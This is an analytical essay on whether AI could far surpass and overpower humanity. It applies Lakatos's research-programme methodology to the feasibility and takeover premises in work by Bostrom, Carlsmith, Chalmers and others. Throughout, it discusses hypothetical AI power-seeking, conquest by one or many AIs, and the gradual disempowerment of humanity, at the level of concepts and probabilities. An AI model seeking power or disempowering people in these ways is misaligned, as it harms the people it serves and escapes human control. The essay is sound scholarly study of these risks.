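# Can AI far surpass and overpower humanity? The capability premises of the AI risk argument

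## Research programmes and two claims about AI capability

The AI risk argument is a family of arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched part of it in 1965, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Its main premises are that it is possible to build AI far more capable than humans, that such AI would be able to overpower or displace humanity, that it might well have goals that conflict with human interests, and that people may build it before they know how to prevent such a conflict. The conclusion is that there is a serious chance of catastrophe.

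Two of these claims are about capability. The feasibility premise is that it is possible to build AI far more capable than humans. The takeover premise is that such AI would be able to overpower or displace humanity. In the abstract of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom briefly argues for the takeover premise by comparison with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

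A person can accept one premise without the other. Someone might agree that a machine will outthink every living scientist and still doubt that this is enough to defeat humanity, because people start out in control of the armies, the power stations and the off switch. Both premises have stronger and weaker versions. The takeover premise, for example, ranges from one machine seizing the world in days to a slow loss of human influence without any seizure. It is only about what AI would be able to do, not what it would want.

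### Three terms from Bostrom

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that thinks far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest", so a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. Good had earlier defined an "ultraintelligent machine" slightly differently, as one that far surpasses any man, however clever. Surpassing the cleverest individual is easier than overpowering eight billion people with institutions and weapons, so a machine that meets Good's definition would not necessarily satisfy the takeover premise.

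A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Members of an online reading group on the book, in the session *Superintelligence 7* by KatjaGrace (2014), applied this definition to the American atomic monopoly after 1945. One thought that the United States might have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities at once and kept replenishing its few bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would hardly have defeated it. The exchange shows how hard the definition is to meet. Whether a technology meets it also depends on circumstances, according to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, since one that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough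 today. The same entry points out that domination may be much harder than destruction, because it may require safety from every present and future attack. An AI could therefore be able to ruin humanity without having a decisive strategic advantage, and some versions of the takeover premise require only the ability to ruin humanity.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine could be a singleton. So could a moral code, if everyone followed it and enforced it on everyone else. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within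 reach.

Singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one will eventually form. Part of the reason, unrelated to AI, is that human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states, a trend that points towards a single order. A decisive advantage could also lead to a singleton, because an agency far enough ahead in AI could use its lead to stop anyone else from catching up. But a singleton is an arrangement of the whole world, and an agent that holds a decisive advantage might decline to bring one about.

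### Core, belt and the straying planet

Nobody can test the takeover premise directly, because the AI it concerns does not exist. People who argue about it have to rely on indirect evidence, and when some of that evidence fails to support their view, they have some freedom to choose what to give up. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher who taught at the London School of Economics, developed an account of how scientists use that freedom and when they abuse it.

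He began by disagreeing with Karl Popper, his senior colleague there. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would prove it wrong, and that scientists should reject it once such an observation has stood up to testing. Lakatos objected that good scientists don't reject theories this way. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearer stars should appear to shift against farther ones over a year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but nobody detected the shift until 1838, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts. Astronomers had long accepted the theory by then. They were right, and the shift had been too small for their instruments to detect.

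Let C be a theory's central claims, such as Newton's three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Let B be the auxiliary assumptions, such as which bodies there are, where they are, how heavy they are, and how the telescope works. Deriving a prediction, O, requires both C and B.

- If C and B are both true, O will happen.
- O does not happen.
- Therefore C and B are not both true.

The mistake may be in C or in B, and logic alone can't show which. Lakatos thought that scientists decide by a standing policy. They treat C as the hard core of a research programme, meaning the central claims that its members decide not to give up when a prediction fails, and they revise B, the protective belt, instead. Lakatos called the rule of sparing the core the negative heuristic. A programme also has a positive heuristic, a partly articulated plan for improving the belt. Newton, for example, first worked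 out his theory for a single point-like planet and a fixed sun, which he knew was wrong. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, and gave all the bodies size. He made many of these changes to resolve difficulties in the theory, not to account for observations that contradicted it.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines a planet that strays slightly from the path astronomers calculated for it. A Newtonian keeps her theory of gravity and supposes that a small, unknown planet is pulling the first one off course. She works out the unknown planet's mass and orbit. Existing telescopes cannot detect it, so she has a bigger one built, or a new kind of instrument. If the new planet appears where she predicted, everyone celebrates a victory for Newton. If it does not, she suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, calculates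 where the cloud must be, and sends up a satellite to look. If the satellite finds no dust, she suggests that the theory behind its instruments may have been false.

Lakatos meant this as a description of science going well, though it can sound like a satire on people who won't admit a mistake. Each revision makes a new prediction that could fail, such as a planet or a cloud in a stated place, and occasionally one is confirmed. Real Newtonians made the same move with mixed results. They correctly predicted planets that no one had seen, but they never found a body that explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. They lived with that anomaly for decades, until Einstein's theory replaced Newton's.

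### Telling good stubbornness from bad

If every programme protects its core, that protection cannot be what separates science from dogma. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that all theories "are born refuted and die refuted". He judged programmes by what their revisions achieve. A programme is progressive if its revisions predict new facts and some of the predictions prove true. It is degenerating if its revisions only explain facts after they are known, or if they predict wrongly. Lakatos gave very little credit for accommodation, which is fitting a theory to known evidence, and reserved it for novel predictions that neither rival theories nor common opinion would have led anyone to expect. Newton's theory implies that a dropped stone falls to the ground, but it earns little credit for this because people already expected it.

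Lakatos's favourite example of a triumphant prediction was the return of Halley's comet. When Newton published, many people took comets for warnings from an angry God, and a little-known theory of Kepler's held that they travelled in straight lines and never returned. Edmond Halley, working with Newton's theory, calculated that one comet was on a long elliptical orbit and would come back. It did, after both men had died. (The period is nearer seventy-six years than the seventy-two Lakatos gives, and nobody predicted the return "to the minute", as he says Halley did.) The example works because no competing view gave any reason to expect to see that comet again.

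Marxism was the opposite case. By Lakatos's account, it began with bold predictions: the working class would sink into absolute poverty, the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised country, and socialist states would have neither revolutions nor conflicts of interest with one another. When these predictions failed, Marxists explained the failures after the event. They used a theory of imperialism to explain rising wages, and found other explanations for the revolution in backward Russia, the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and the conflict between the Soviet Union and China. Lakatos was not a neutral judge. He had been a Stalinist official in Hungary before he turned against Marxism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he wanted a criterion that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science. Even so, the pattern he described is easy to recognise and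 does not depend on his motives.

The test has two weaknesses when applied to a live dispute. First, it sets no time limit. Lakatos asked only that new predictions succeed "intermittently", and he wanted young programmes treated leniently, since they may need decades to get going. His friend and critic Paul Feyerabend reasonably asked, "why not wait a bit longer?" Second, its verdicts can reverse. In 1974 Peter Urbach, encouraged by Lakatos, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn documented large rises in scores between generations, far too fast for heredity to explain, and the environmental programme took the lead.

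### Two senses of "unfalsifiable"

Critics often call a theory unfalsifiable without elaborating. Applied to a hard core, the word can mean that the programme's members decline to give the core up, or that its claims predict nothing observable until someone adds auxiliary assumptions. Newton's four laws are unfalsifiable in both senses. Astronomers held on to them, and the laws alone do not imply that any point of light will appear in the night sky.

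The second sense applies fairly strongly to the feasibility premise. The premise is that AI far more capable than humans can be built, which by itself implies nothing about any particular year or method. It is also an existential claim, meaning that it requires only that some way of building such AI exists. Failed attempts never contradict it, because the next attempt may work, though a single success would prove it. The takeover premise is a conditional about what such AI would be able to do, and until the AI exists, nobody can observe whether it could overpower humanity.

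Neither premise yields a testable prediction without added assumptions, for instance about how much computing power human-level thinking takes and how fast hardware improves. The resulting predictions are dates, and many have been wrong. Bostrom remarks that people have expected human-level machines since the 1940s, usually in about twenty years, and that the expected date has receded by one year every year. He gives up the dates but still holds that such machines are possible, arguing that the technical difficulties were greater than the pioneers foresaw, but that this doesn't make AI impossible. His reasoning is sound, but like the astronomer who posits an unseen planet, he keeps the theory by revising an added assumption. Whether that was a good move depends on what the revised view went on to predict.

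Sceptics can also shield their position from refutation. Early AI researchers built programs expressly to rebut claims of the form "No machine could ever do X", and a sceptic who responds to each such program by naming another X is also revising a protective belt. We should therefore compare the two sides by their predictions. "AI systems will improve" was a bold forecast in some decades but is now common opinion, so its coming true no longer favours either side.

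Some programmes may not warrant a verdict of either progressive or degenerating. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third category, stagnant, for programmes whose members cannot test them because of outside constraints. Branahl had fundamental physics in mind, but the category also fits the strongest versions of the takeover premise fairly well. It fits the feasibility premise less well, since engineers build and measure new AI systems all the time. Defenders of a failing programme could also use stagnation as an excuse, so anyone who claims it should be able to name the outside constraint.

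### What it means to apply this to AI risk

Reading the AI risk argument as a Lakatosian research programme is an interpretation. Its defenders rarely describe themselves in these terms, and few have said which claims they would keep whatever happened. The argument is also not a scientific theory in the way that Newton's is. But Lakatos himself stretched the scheme beyond scientific theories. He judged Rudolf Carnap's work on inductive logic, a philosophical project with no observations to predict, by whether it was still solving its original problem. He thought it had drifted from the question of how facts support scientific theories to problems about coloured balls in an urn.

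A harder problem is telling what is in the core. Lakatos conceded that one can do this only in hindsight, and Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, adds that even then historians need clear rules, or they will pick whatever suits them. Allan also discusses Alan Musgrave's objection that Newtonians did not protect their laws by decision. Some proposed changing the law of gravitation. Allan argues that the law survived because its inverse-square form made geometrical sense, as it did for light and heat, and any altered law would have explained less.

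The same could hold for AI. A defender may keep the feasibility premise through repeated disappointments because she has resolved to, or because she thinks the reasons for it are good and the disappointments did not weaken them. The two cases look alike to an observer for a long time. They differ in whether she can describe an observation that would change her mind, and in what she does if that observation is made.

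## What the two capability premises say, from weakest to strongest

People who argue about whether AI could overpower humanity may have quite different events in mind, such as a machine that outwits every government at once or an economy in which people slowly stop mattering. The best-known statements of the argument differ in the same way. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a single machine on whose actions our fate would depend. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* (2026) uses only two premises. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), by the critic Landau-Taylor, lists the assumptions that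 he thinks the whole case relies on.

The table separates three versions of each capability premise and gives the wording from these texts that comes closest to each.

| Version | What it claims | Closest wording |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible in principle | Physics allows AI far more capable than people. | Landau-Taylor: "philosophically possible" |
| Feasible in practice | People can build such AI with resources within their reach. | Carlsmith: "possible and financially feasible" |
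| Feasible soon after human-level AI | Once AI matches people, AI that far surpasses them soon follows. | Cappelen and colleagues: a risk of "exponential growth in intelligence" |
| Loss of control by any route | Humanity could lose control to AI systems as a whole, with or without a fight. | Carlsmith: AI power-seeking that disempowers humanity "in aggregate" |
| Conquest by many AIs | Many AIs acting together could overpower humanity. | Cappelen and colleagues: "strategic competition" between people and millions of AIs |
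| Conquest by one AI | One AI could overpower the rest of the world, other AIs included. | *Superintelligence*: our fate would depend on "the machine superintelligence"; Yudkowsky and Soares: "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" |

### Which versions imply which

Feasibility in practice implies feasibility in principle, because nobody can build what physics forbids. The reverse doesn't hold, since physics may allow machines that no one will ever be able to afford. The claim about speed is conditional, so someone could accept that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI and still think human-level AI will never arrive. To derive feasibility in practice from this claim, we have to add that people can build human-level AI.

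If one AI could defeat everyone else, then a group of AIs that included it could defeat humanity, provided the others stayed out of its way. If either kind of conquest is possible, humanity could lose control. The reverse implications don't hold. For example, a million AIs working together might be able to defeat humanity even if none of them could do it alone.

Loss of control by any route is the weakest takeover claim only because it covers every route. These include conquest and gradual disempowerment, in which AI slowly replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. People might hand over their jobs, weapons and public offices one at a time while still able to win a fight at every stage, or they might refuse to hand over anything and then lose a war. Neither claim implies the other, so gradual disempowerment is not a weaker form of conquest, and an argument that soldiers and power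 cuts would defeat any machine does not rule it out. A defender who responds to that argument by switching to gradual disempowerment is making a new claim, which needs its own evidence.

The strongest feasibility claim lends some support to the strongest takeover claim. Carlsmith notes that if capabilities rise very fast, a short lead in time can become a large advantage over competitors, and the world has less time to learn from early failures. That makes conquest by one AI more likely, though an attempt could still fail.

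The two premises also depend on how capable the AI has to be. Carlsmith requires less than superintelligence. His systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what they would gain from power over people. Requiring less capability makes it easier to show that people can build the AI, but harder to show that it could overpower them.

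### What humanity would lose

In *My views on doom* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes takeover from extinction, since AI systems could come to govern the world without killing everyone. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes:

- extinction
- near-extinction, in which the human population falls drastically for thousands of years
- loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices
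- loss of control, in which AI systems rule politically but may leave people largely free in their personal lives

Cappelen and colleagues count loss of control alone as survival. They would therefore classify mild rule by AIs with values of their own as a survival story, whereas Christiano would classify it as a takeover.

This is one reason to be cautious about "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several estimates, including 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's figure is for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not be extinction. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave 10–20% and called such numbers wild guesses.

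Axios also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. If so, those systems did not meet even the weakest version of the takeover premise. But this does not refute the premise, which is about AI far more capable than people.

### The claims in two books

Bostrom's wording leaves some room for interpretation. In the synopsis of *Superintelligence*, he writes that a machine with more general intelligence than ours "could become very powerful", and that our fate would then depend on it. Our fate could depend on a machine that hadn't defeated us, as a patient's fate depends on a surgeon. His "decisive strategic advantage" is a more demanding condition. He also compares us with gorillas, but their fate depends on a whole species, so the comparison would fit a large population of AIs more naturally than the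 single machine in his conclusion.

The synopsis treats the idea that machine brains will one day surpass human brains only as a condition. Bostrom then asks about constructing a "seed AI", a first system that could improve itself, but that question belongs with the claim about speed.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a conditional too. "If anyone builds it" leaves open whether anyone can. "Everyone dies" combines a claim about capability, that the machine could kill everyone, with a claim about goals, that it would. Chilson (2026), who reviewed the book for *Reason* magazine in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, quotes them as writing that they "do not mean that as hyperbole". He also attributes to them the belief that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence, and objects that they lack the extraordinary evidence such an extraordinary claim requires.

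The inevitability claim goes beyond the title, because a reader could agree that superintelligence would kill everyone and still expect governments to prevent anyone from building it. Killing everyone also would not necessarily require a decisive strategic advantage.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His premises are about what will happen by 2070, and each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The labels in this table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) by the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, who added them to make the premises easier to discuss.

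| Premise | What it claims | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with the three properties described above. | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy it. | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build attractive-looking ones that would. | 40% | 20.8% |
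| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. | 95% | 5.1% |

Possibility and Disempowerment are the premises most directly about capability. Possibility means that building the AI is feasible in practice by a set date. Carlsmith does not defend his 65% estimate for this premise in the report, and he encourages readers with other forecasts to use their own. AI has advanced enough since 2021 to justify a higher number, but even 100% would raise his overall estimate only to 7.9%. Setting Disempowerment to 100% instead would raise it to 12.8%, so more of his optimism comes from doubt about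 whether the damage would grow into a complete loss of human power.

But Disempowerment also depends on how people respond. By that point, AI systems have already caused about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina, and people have probably noticed. Carlsmith expects that they might recall products, pass laws or agree to worldwide bans. His 40% therefore reflects both the systems' capabilities and people's efforts to stop them. It still bears on the takeover premise, because whatever will happen must be possible. On the same assumptions, anyone who gives Disempowerment 40% must give at least 40% to the claim that the systems could disempower humanity.

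The phrase "in aggregate" also covers cases in which many systems with different aims each take a little power and none takes over the world. Carlsmith allows that these systems might gain much of their power peacefully, by providing valuable goods and services. *Shorter version of report on existential risk* compares advanced AI to "a second advanced species", which suggests a population more than a single ruler. But Carlsmith's estimate leaves out catastrophes in which no misaligned AI seeks power, so it does not cover every kind of gradual disempowerment.

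Carlsmith also says which parts of the argument he considers essential. Other writers had suggested that the case for AI risk had drifted over the years. He replies that the basic argument has stayed fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and with the wrong objectives they might have reasons to disempower people. He doesn't think a sudden or concentrated rise of AI is essential. In Lakatos's terms, this puts conquest by one AI in the protective belt of his argument.

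In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his 2021 total to above 10%, without publishing new figures for the report's separate premises. Doubling his number for either Alignment Difficulty or Disempowerment would be enough to produce this change, so the new total doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about capability. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) put the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and does not mention the six premises, so it is only roughly comparable to his earlier totals.

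Carlsmith never put much weight on the exact figures. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also discusses what Yudkowsky calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". If people are reluctant to give any single step a very high probability, then splitting an argument into more steps will lower the overall probability, whatever the truth. To check for this, he restated his case in three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that the check was weak, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He adds that using very few premises can hide how many separate things must be true.

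### Two premises and a definition

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use as few premises as anyone could:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

The feasibility premise, that AI will become extremely powerful, already contains most of the takeover premise. Cappelen and colleagues define extremely powerful systems as ones with "the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival". A machine that outthinks every living scientist but could not endanger humanity is not extremely powerful in this sense. Defending the feasibility premise therefore means showing both that people will build very capable AI and that this AI could threaten humanity's survival. The main questions left for the takeover premise are whether the AI would want to destroy humanity and whether people would stop it in time.

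The paper describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that meant to.

The definition has two advantages. It doesn't assume that a clever AI is a dangerous one, as a looser argument might. It also doesn't require superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues describe another route, "supernumerosity", in which millions of AIs with only human-level ability control much of the economy and many weapons. The premise could therefore still be true even if, as some sceptics argue, intelligence is not a single quantity and it makes no sense to call a machine superintelligent.

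The drawback is that evidence for one claim can look like evidence for both. The paper supports its opening premise partly with the prospect of AI improving AI, and partly with scaling laws, which describe how AI systems become more accurate as developers use more computing power. Both are reasons to expect more capable AI, but they don't show that humanity would be unable to withstand it. The paper deliberately leaves aside how the destruction would happen, whether by military weapons, an engineered virus or economic displacement. In the supernumerosity example, the AIs already control weapons because people have put them in charge. That is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show that AIs could seize weapons from people who had kept control of them.

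The definition also makes different sceptics look alike. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that people will build superintelligence and, if they do, a 30% chance that it could threaten humanity's survival. Bob thinks the chance of superintelligence is only 27%, but is certain that it could threaten humanity's survival. If we ignore bans and other routes to dangerous AI, both put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 27% and the chance of a technical plateau at 73%. Yet Ann expects people to build a superintelligence that humanity can withstand, and better research on AI would do little to settle her disagreement with Bob.

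Better defences could also change whether an AI counts as extremely powerful. If governments learned to stop any engineered virus, an AI whose only dangerous ability was designing viruses would no longer count, even though the AI itself had not changed. Under this scheme, better defences would look like a lack of progress in AI.

Their probabilities have the same problem, because none of the calculations includes a separate entry for doubts like Ann's. To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply together the chances that each way of surviving fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance of success, it is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand. (The most optimistic of these views makes destruction 6,561 times less likely than the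 most pessimistic does, and survival only about three times more likely. They mistakenly write that it makes survival 6,561 times more likely.) They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%.

In a published reply, *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects only to the claim that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity. Nation-states also have goals that conflict with those of many people, he argues, but that alone gives us little reason to expect very powerful states to destroy humanity. He asks for a concrete mechanism, which might include both the means of destruction, such as nuclear weapons, and the psychology of whoever controls them. This is a fair request, but an extremely powerful AI, as defined in the argument, already has the means. By asking about the means, Svarc is therefore challenging a capability premise that he doesn't explicitly dispute.

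Thorstad makes a similar shift when he discusses Carlsmith. He writes that critics might challenge Possibility by doubting that people can build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070", but Carlsmith's Possibility requires only that the systems excel at some tasks that bring significant power. A later premise addresses whether that would be enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad does recognise a separate challenge to Disempowerment, which is to distinguish several meanings of the word and ask whether the worst will happen. He also states all six premises without making each depend on the ones before it, so readers cannot simply attach Carlsmith's percentages to Thorstad's list and multiply them.

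### A critic's list of premises

Writing in *Palladium Magazine*, Landau-Taylor says that the case for AI doom relies on the following claims:

- Superintelligent AI is philosophically possible.
- It is practical to build.
- It would be "more or less all-powerful from a mere human perspective".
- It would be unfriendly to humanity by default.
- A very difficult engineering programme could align it with human values.
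- Current research and development methods can produce it.
- Recent chatbot-style AI is a major step towards it.

Four of these claims are about feasibility. They are worth separating because someone could believe that superintelligence is practical to build and still think that chatbots are a dead end. But the argument doesn't need all four. Superintelligence built in the next century by some method unrelated to chatbots could be just as dangerous. The claims about current methods and chatbots matter mostly for how soon the danger would arrive.

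His version of the takeover premise is stronger than it has to be. To overpower humanity, an AI only needs to be stronger than humanity's defences, which is far short of being all-powerful. So a proof that no machine could be nearly omnipotent would not refute Carlsmith's argument.

Landau-Taylor rates the premises from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven". He does not say in the essay which premise gets which rating, so we can't tell how much of his scepticism is about capability. He accepts that there are consistent philosophical arguments that human-level AI is possible, but thinks nobody has a good argument for when it will arrive.

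Landau-Taylor also observes that the movement's leading thinkers are less attached to early dates than their followers are. He compares them to Marx, who held that communism would come eventually, while many of Marx's followers expected to live to see it. If Landau-Taylor is right, the leaders treat the possibility of superintelligence as part of the hard core and its date as part of the protective belt. He adds that such patterns have no direct bearing on whether the claims are true.

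## Whether far-superhuman AI can be built

Most arguments for the feasibility premise start from the human brain, which weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on roughly 20 watts, and can learn chess, chemistry or Portuguese. If one arrangement of matter can do this, perhaps another can do it as well or better. This is a strong reason to think physics allows such machines, but it gives much less support to the claim that engineers will manage to build them.

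### The brain as an existence proof

The argument has five steps:

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. A brain is a physical system whose parts obey physical laws.
3. So some physical systems have general intelligence.
4. People could, in principle, make a physical system that does what the brain does.
5. So artificial general intelligence is possible in principle.

Anyone who rejects step 2 has to hold that a non-physical process steers what the brain does. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) sees little evidence for such a process, though he doesn't consider the question settled. He takes this position even though he has some sympathy for the view that consciousness itself is not physical.

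Step 4 is more open to dispute. Chalmers supports it with brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal workings in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The mathematician Roger Penrose has argued that no ordinary computer could do this, because the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures. Chalmers replies that those processes would still be physical, so people could build a machine that uses them too. The philosopher John Searle objects that a machine could imitate the brain perfectly and still understand nothing. This objection hardly matters for capability, because a machine that could outmanoeuvre every general would be just as dangerous if it understood nothing. Chalmers accordingly measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

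He also argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The weak point of this argument is that evolution may have been lucky. Only an intelligent species can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve, so our existence doesn't show that the odds were good. Evolution may have needed a history too long and complicated for anyone to repeat.

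Chalmers allows that human-level AI could take centuries, whereas I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers also admits that many of the failed forecasts were reasonable when people made them, so their failure should make us reassess our beliefs. He counts these failures as evidence against the central claim as well as its timing, though he still thinks the balance of evidence clearly favours the claim.

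### Room above the human level

The existence proof reaches only as far as human intelligence. To get further, defenders usually argue that nothing about the human level makes it a maximum:

1. Biology limits the brain's size, energy supply and signal speed.
2. Machines have much looser limits.
3. A mind with more of these resources can think better or faster.
4. So a machine could think better or faster than any human.

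The first two steps are easy to check. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and the brain already uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. The table gives approximate figures. Bostrom uses similar ones for switching and signal speed in *Superintelligence*.

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.4 kilograms | One or more large buildings |
| Power | 20 watts | A billion watts or more at the largest sites |
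| Fastest switching | 200 times a second | 2 billion times a second |
| Fastest signals | 120 metres a second | 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |

A billion watts would power 50 million human brains. Signal speed limits how large a mind can grow, because parts that are too far apart can't exchange signals fast enough to work together. At 120 metres a second, a signal takes more than a millisecond to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. In optical fibre, a signal would cross a building 100 metres long in half a microsecond.

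Step 3 is less secure, because extra resources help only a system that is organised to use them. Elephants have about three times as many neurons as people but don't do chemistry. Laptops twenty years ago ran at 2 billion cycles a second but couldn't hold a conversation. A processor also does far less in one cycle than the brain does, since the brain has over a hundred trillion connections working at once. Chalmers thought that the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close to finding them.

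Still, he thinks it unlikely that evolution has recently reached or come close to the upper limit of possible intelligence. Bostrom adds that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, since we started one almost as soon as we could.

Miles argues the opposite in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*. He writes that natural selection stopped making our ancestors cleverer once they could live in large groups held together by culture, and that the same would happen to any species anywhere. Even if he is right about evolution, the ceiling he describes is a limit on natural selection, which engineers don't depend on. If anything, his account supports the case that far-superhuman AI can be built, because it implies that human intelligence stopped rising for social reasons and not because it reached a physical limit. Miles also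 goes on to warn about advanced AI.

Google DeepMind assumes in its safety planning that AI will not stop at the human level. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company's researchers call this the "no human ceiling assumption." They argue that AI already outperforms people at several tasks and is becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks. They also looked for a principled reason why progress would stop at the level of the best humans, and didn't find one.

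Chess is their clearest example. The best program was rated 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. That gap gives the program an expected score of 98.8%. The exact percentage is doubtful, since programs earn their ratings mostly by playing one another, but no one disputes the gap. They also cite Go and the prediction of protein structures. These cases show that the human level is not a maximum for some hard tasks, though they don't show this for running a war or a laboratory.

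The researchers describe their failed search for a principled reason as "somewhat anecdotal" evidence. It is slightly stronger than that, because even the best-known impossibility arguments don't provide such a reason. Those arguments are meant to show that machines cannot reach human-level intelligence at all, not that they could reach it but go no further. The company's decision to adopt the assumption is not additional evidence, because a safety team should prepare for superhuman AI even if it thinks such AI is only fairly likely.

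Physics limits computing power. The same researchers cite a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd which implies that computing power cannot keep doubling every eighteen months beyond about 2250. That date is an upper bound, not a forecast, but it leaves room for enormous growth.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom describes three forms of superintelligence, and the evidence for them is not equally good.

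A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes. This form needs the fewest assumptions, because it requires only a working brain emulation and a faster computer to run it. But an experiment on mice would still take as long as it does now, so the advantage would be much larger in mathematics than in medicine.

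A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. Companies and scientific communities are modest precedents. How much adding more minds helps depends on the task and on how well they work together. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves in an internet chess game against Garry Kasparov, then world champion. They played well but still lost. Copies of one AI might coordinate much better than strangers on the internet, but they might also all make the same mistakes.

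A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than chimpanzees. Most people imagine this kind when they hear the word "superintelligence". Of the three kinds, there is the least evidence for this one, since nobody has observed such an intelligence. Bostrom argues that any of the three could eventually develop the other two, so it may not matter much which comes first.

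### Chalmers's argument by extension

Chalmers defines "AI" as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" as one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues from AI to AI+ as follows:

1. If people produce AI, they will do it by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems.
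2. If the method is extendible, people will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.
4. So if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless something prevents people from using their abilities.

The exceptions in the last step, which he calls defeaters, include disasters, bans and lack of interest. He avoids defining a defeater as anything that stops superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion true whatever happened.

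Chalmers says that steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so nearly everything depends on step 1. Some methods clearly aren't extendible. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time, but improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because copying a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Emulation therefore doesn't lead beyond the human level, even though it gives the most direct reason to believe that people can reach that level. A faster emulation would count as superintelligent for Bostrom, but Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence. He suggests instead that emulations would help researchers find an extendible method, such as machine learning or artificial evolution. That is plausible, since researchers could experiment on an emulated brain in ways that they can't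 on a living one.

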